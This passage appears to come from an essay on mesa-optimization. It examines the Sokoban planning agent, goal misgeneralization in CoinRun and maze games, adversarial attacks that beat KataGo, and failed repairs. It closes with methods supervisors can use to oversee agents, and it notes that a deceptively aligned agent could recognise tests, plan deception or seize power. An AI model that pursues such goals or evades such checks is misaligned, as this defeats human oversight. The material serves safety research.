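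A third reply is that the line between search and heuristics is too vague to look for. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* says the definition, read literally, might include the attention layers of any transformer, because they scan many inputs and give weight to a few. *Searching for Searching for Search* tries to write a better definition, but the result covers any process that repeatedly turns one set of options into another until a single action is left. It concludes that this is too broad to help anyone examine a network.

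*Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that inner search will improve gradually as models get stronger, with no clear warning sign when it begins. On this view, the ability to make long-term plans raises the risk of disaster more than any other feature of inner search. A model that can search only a few steps ahead probably couldn't carry out a takeover, whatever its goal.

"Does this network search?" is too vague a question to make a good safety test, though the vagueness doesn't make the danger any smaller. A supervisor would learn more by measuring how far ahead the network plans and in how many kinds of situations, and by testing whether its plans change when somebody alters its apparent target.

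### Whether the Sokoban agent qualifies

The 2019 argument was theoretical, and no mesa-optimizers were known at the time. Taufeeque and colleagues now cite their Sokoban agent as proof that there are agentic mesa-optimizers, which act over many steps to reach a goal. They point to the agent's internal planning and to a learned value function that differs from its training reward.

During training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, so shorter solutions earned more. But the values in the path channels, where the network stores its planned routes, don't reflect length. The agent favours short routes only because they usually connect first, so the researchers could get it to choose a longer one. The six extra pushes on that route would lose it only 0.6 points, while finishing a level earns 10, so the mismatch is harmless here.

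Whether the agent meets the 2019 definition depends on how strictly you read it. The agent chooses between alternative routes, but without comparing the total values of complete plans, which Taufeeque and colleagues required of a search in 2024. The claim that it is a mesa-optimizer therefore relies on a looser idea of search than their earlier one.

The requirement for an explicit objective is harder to meet. The path channels contain something like a running estimate of which pushes are worth making, but nobody has found a separate part that represents the goal "every box on a target" and that researchers could swap for another goal. The agent therefore fits a loose version of the definition, because it plans towards a goal using an internal model of the game, but it doesn't clearly fit the strict version.

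The agent also illustrates a problem with reading a network's objective from its internals. A supervisor who looked only at the values in its path channels would conclude that the agent is indifferent to length, even though it takes the shorter route more often than an indifferent agent would.

### Wrong goals without proof of search

The most worrying part of the 2019 argument is that an agent could competently pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. The Sokoban study doesn't report this, but *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it in simple video games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but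 usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with symbols | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
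| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys, reward only for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

The third case is a little different because the test contained no yellow line, so neither choice was clearly wrong. Training had left the goal ambiguous, and the agent happened to generalise by colour instead of shape.

Success rates can hide this kind of failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained with the coin on the right still collected it in 59.13% of levels with the coin elsewhere. But a simple program that cycled through three ways of moving right collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava better.

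To separate a wrong goal from a loss of ability, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One probability, p_agt(τ), is how likely the path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals. The other, p_dev(τ), is how likely it would be under a fixed rule for acting, averaged over many such rules. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new situation and, on average,

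p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

In a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99% probability that a policy that went to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. It gave a probability of about 7% for a policy that had memorised a path and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The method also uses only behaviour, so it can't show whether an agent searches.

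Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. An agent doesn't need a plan to run to the right, but it might need one to find the corner of an unfamiliar maze, and a network without memory can represent a plan, as the Sokoban ResNet did. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of the maze networks and found several channels that track the cheese, even though the network often heads for the corner. The paper concludes that the network pursues more than one goal. That is closer to competing tendencies than to the single objective in the 2019 argument.

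The CoinRun agent didn't have one consistent goal either. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall in all 114 cases. Anyone who took the critic's estimates for the agent's objective would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

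These experiments show that an agent can competently pursue a wrong goal using only learned habits, at least in simple games. They can't show whether search would make the failure worse. To find out, researchers could train one agent that searches and one that doesn't on the same misleading levels, then test both on steadily less familiar levels. If the 2019 argument is right, the agent that searches should keep reaching the wrong goal long after the other starts getting stuck.

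### Superhuman Go programs and a weak opponent

Learned intuition can also fail when the goal is right. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called the adversary, to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its moves. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

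The adversary wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that human amateurs can beat it.

| Positions KataGo's search visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Search therefore helps but is far from a practical fix, probably because it depends on the network to suggest moves and judge positions. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search will spend little time on the moves that threaten it, and may not find the danger until one of its lines reaches the capture.

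For most of a typical loss, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before its stones are captured. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition can be trusted, and this applies to KataGo's estimates too.

The weakness extends beyond one program and one sequence of moves. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other people have used the strategy against several other strong programs.

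These results make a long record of good conduct less reassuring in an agent that relies on learned responses. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. That record provided evidence about ordinary games, but little about positions that a strong player would have no reason to create.

### Attempts to repair the Go programs

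KataGo's developer responded by starting some of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained such rings. The updated program learned to beat the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 47% of its games against a May 2023 version that used 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and tried two other repairs. First, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. Second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer. KataGo's network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, which its developer had suggested might be why it misjudges large rings.

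| Repair | New attack | Visits per move by the repaired program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | KataGo gives away two stones for no reason | 512 | 91% |
| Same version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More such positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
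| Same program | Ring, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two repairs worked well against the attacks the programs had trained on, but none of the three withstood a newly trained attacker. The vision transformer's failure also shows that the original network type isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore positions that it and its opponent both misjudge.

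The repairs did make attacks harder, especially when combined with search. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of its games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that the 65% win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding the attacks is difficult. In the nine-round experiment, it took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

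A novice can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation, but the programs learned to resist particular rings and still lost to slightly different ones. This is what you would expect if they had stored more patterns without learning the general idea.

### What a supervisor can do

If an agent searches, a supervisor can try to read its plans and learn how it chooses between them. In the maze with doors, the supervisor would check whether the planned route leads to doors or to red objects, ideally in a test where the two are in different places. If the target is stored separately, the supervisor might be able to replace it and keep the agent's abilities. When the whole search is too tangled to identify, *Searching for Searching for Search* recommends looking for parts of it, such as the options the agent is considering. An option that involved deceiving people or seizing power would be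 a warning even if nobody understood how the agent evaluated it.

It is unclear how much current research helps answer this question. When Jenner and colleagues published evidence of look-ahead in Leela, Jenner's personal assessment was that the results were "only mildly useful for AI safety", mainly because the usual safety concerns about learned search involve a compact, explicit objective or a general search that someone could redirect to a new goal. The team didn't look for either in Leela, but Jenner thinks it is unlikely to contain a search that can be redirected. Leela could search using many chess-specific rules without representing the aim of winning anywhere.

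Jenner also doubts that a vague, high-level description of a network's algorithm would directly help with safety. If supervisors care about one particular part of a network, finding it with a probe may be easier than first working out the whole algorithm. This assessment seems fair for Leela. The Sokoban results are more encouraging because researchers could read and change the agent's routes, but they redirected only individual plans, not the goal.

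For an agent that relies on intuition, the most useful step is to widen the range of situations in training and testing. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the CoinRun agent's tendency to ignore it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. The maze agent needed much more variety, and kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across a fairly large region.

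Varying a feature during training helps only if developers think of the right feature. The researchers who ran the coin test knew that the coin's position mattered because they had designed the test around it. Nobody thought to include rings of stones in KataGo's training until an attacker had found them. Developers can also train their own attackers before release to find the features they missed, and should expect to repeat this after each repair.

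While an agent is in use, a supervisor can watch for inputs unlike the agent's training data and pass those cases to a person or a slower check. This requires a measure of unfamiliarity separate from the agent's own confidence, since KataGo's confidence was highest in exactly the positions it misjudged. Even a separate measure may miss familiar parts in an unusual arrangement. More search is also worth trying, but the Go results suggest that it will reduce such failures without eliminating them.

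Supervisors often won't know how much an agent searches, and many agents probably combine search with intuition. Tests that separate the intended goal from its likely substitutes, such as moving the coin, are a good place to start because they work however much the agent searches. They would not expose a deceptively aligned agent that recognised the test. To catch such an agent, a supervisor would also need some way to examine its plans or objective directly.
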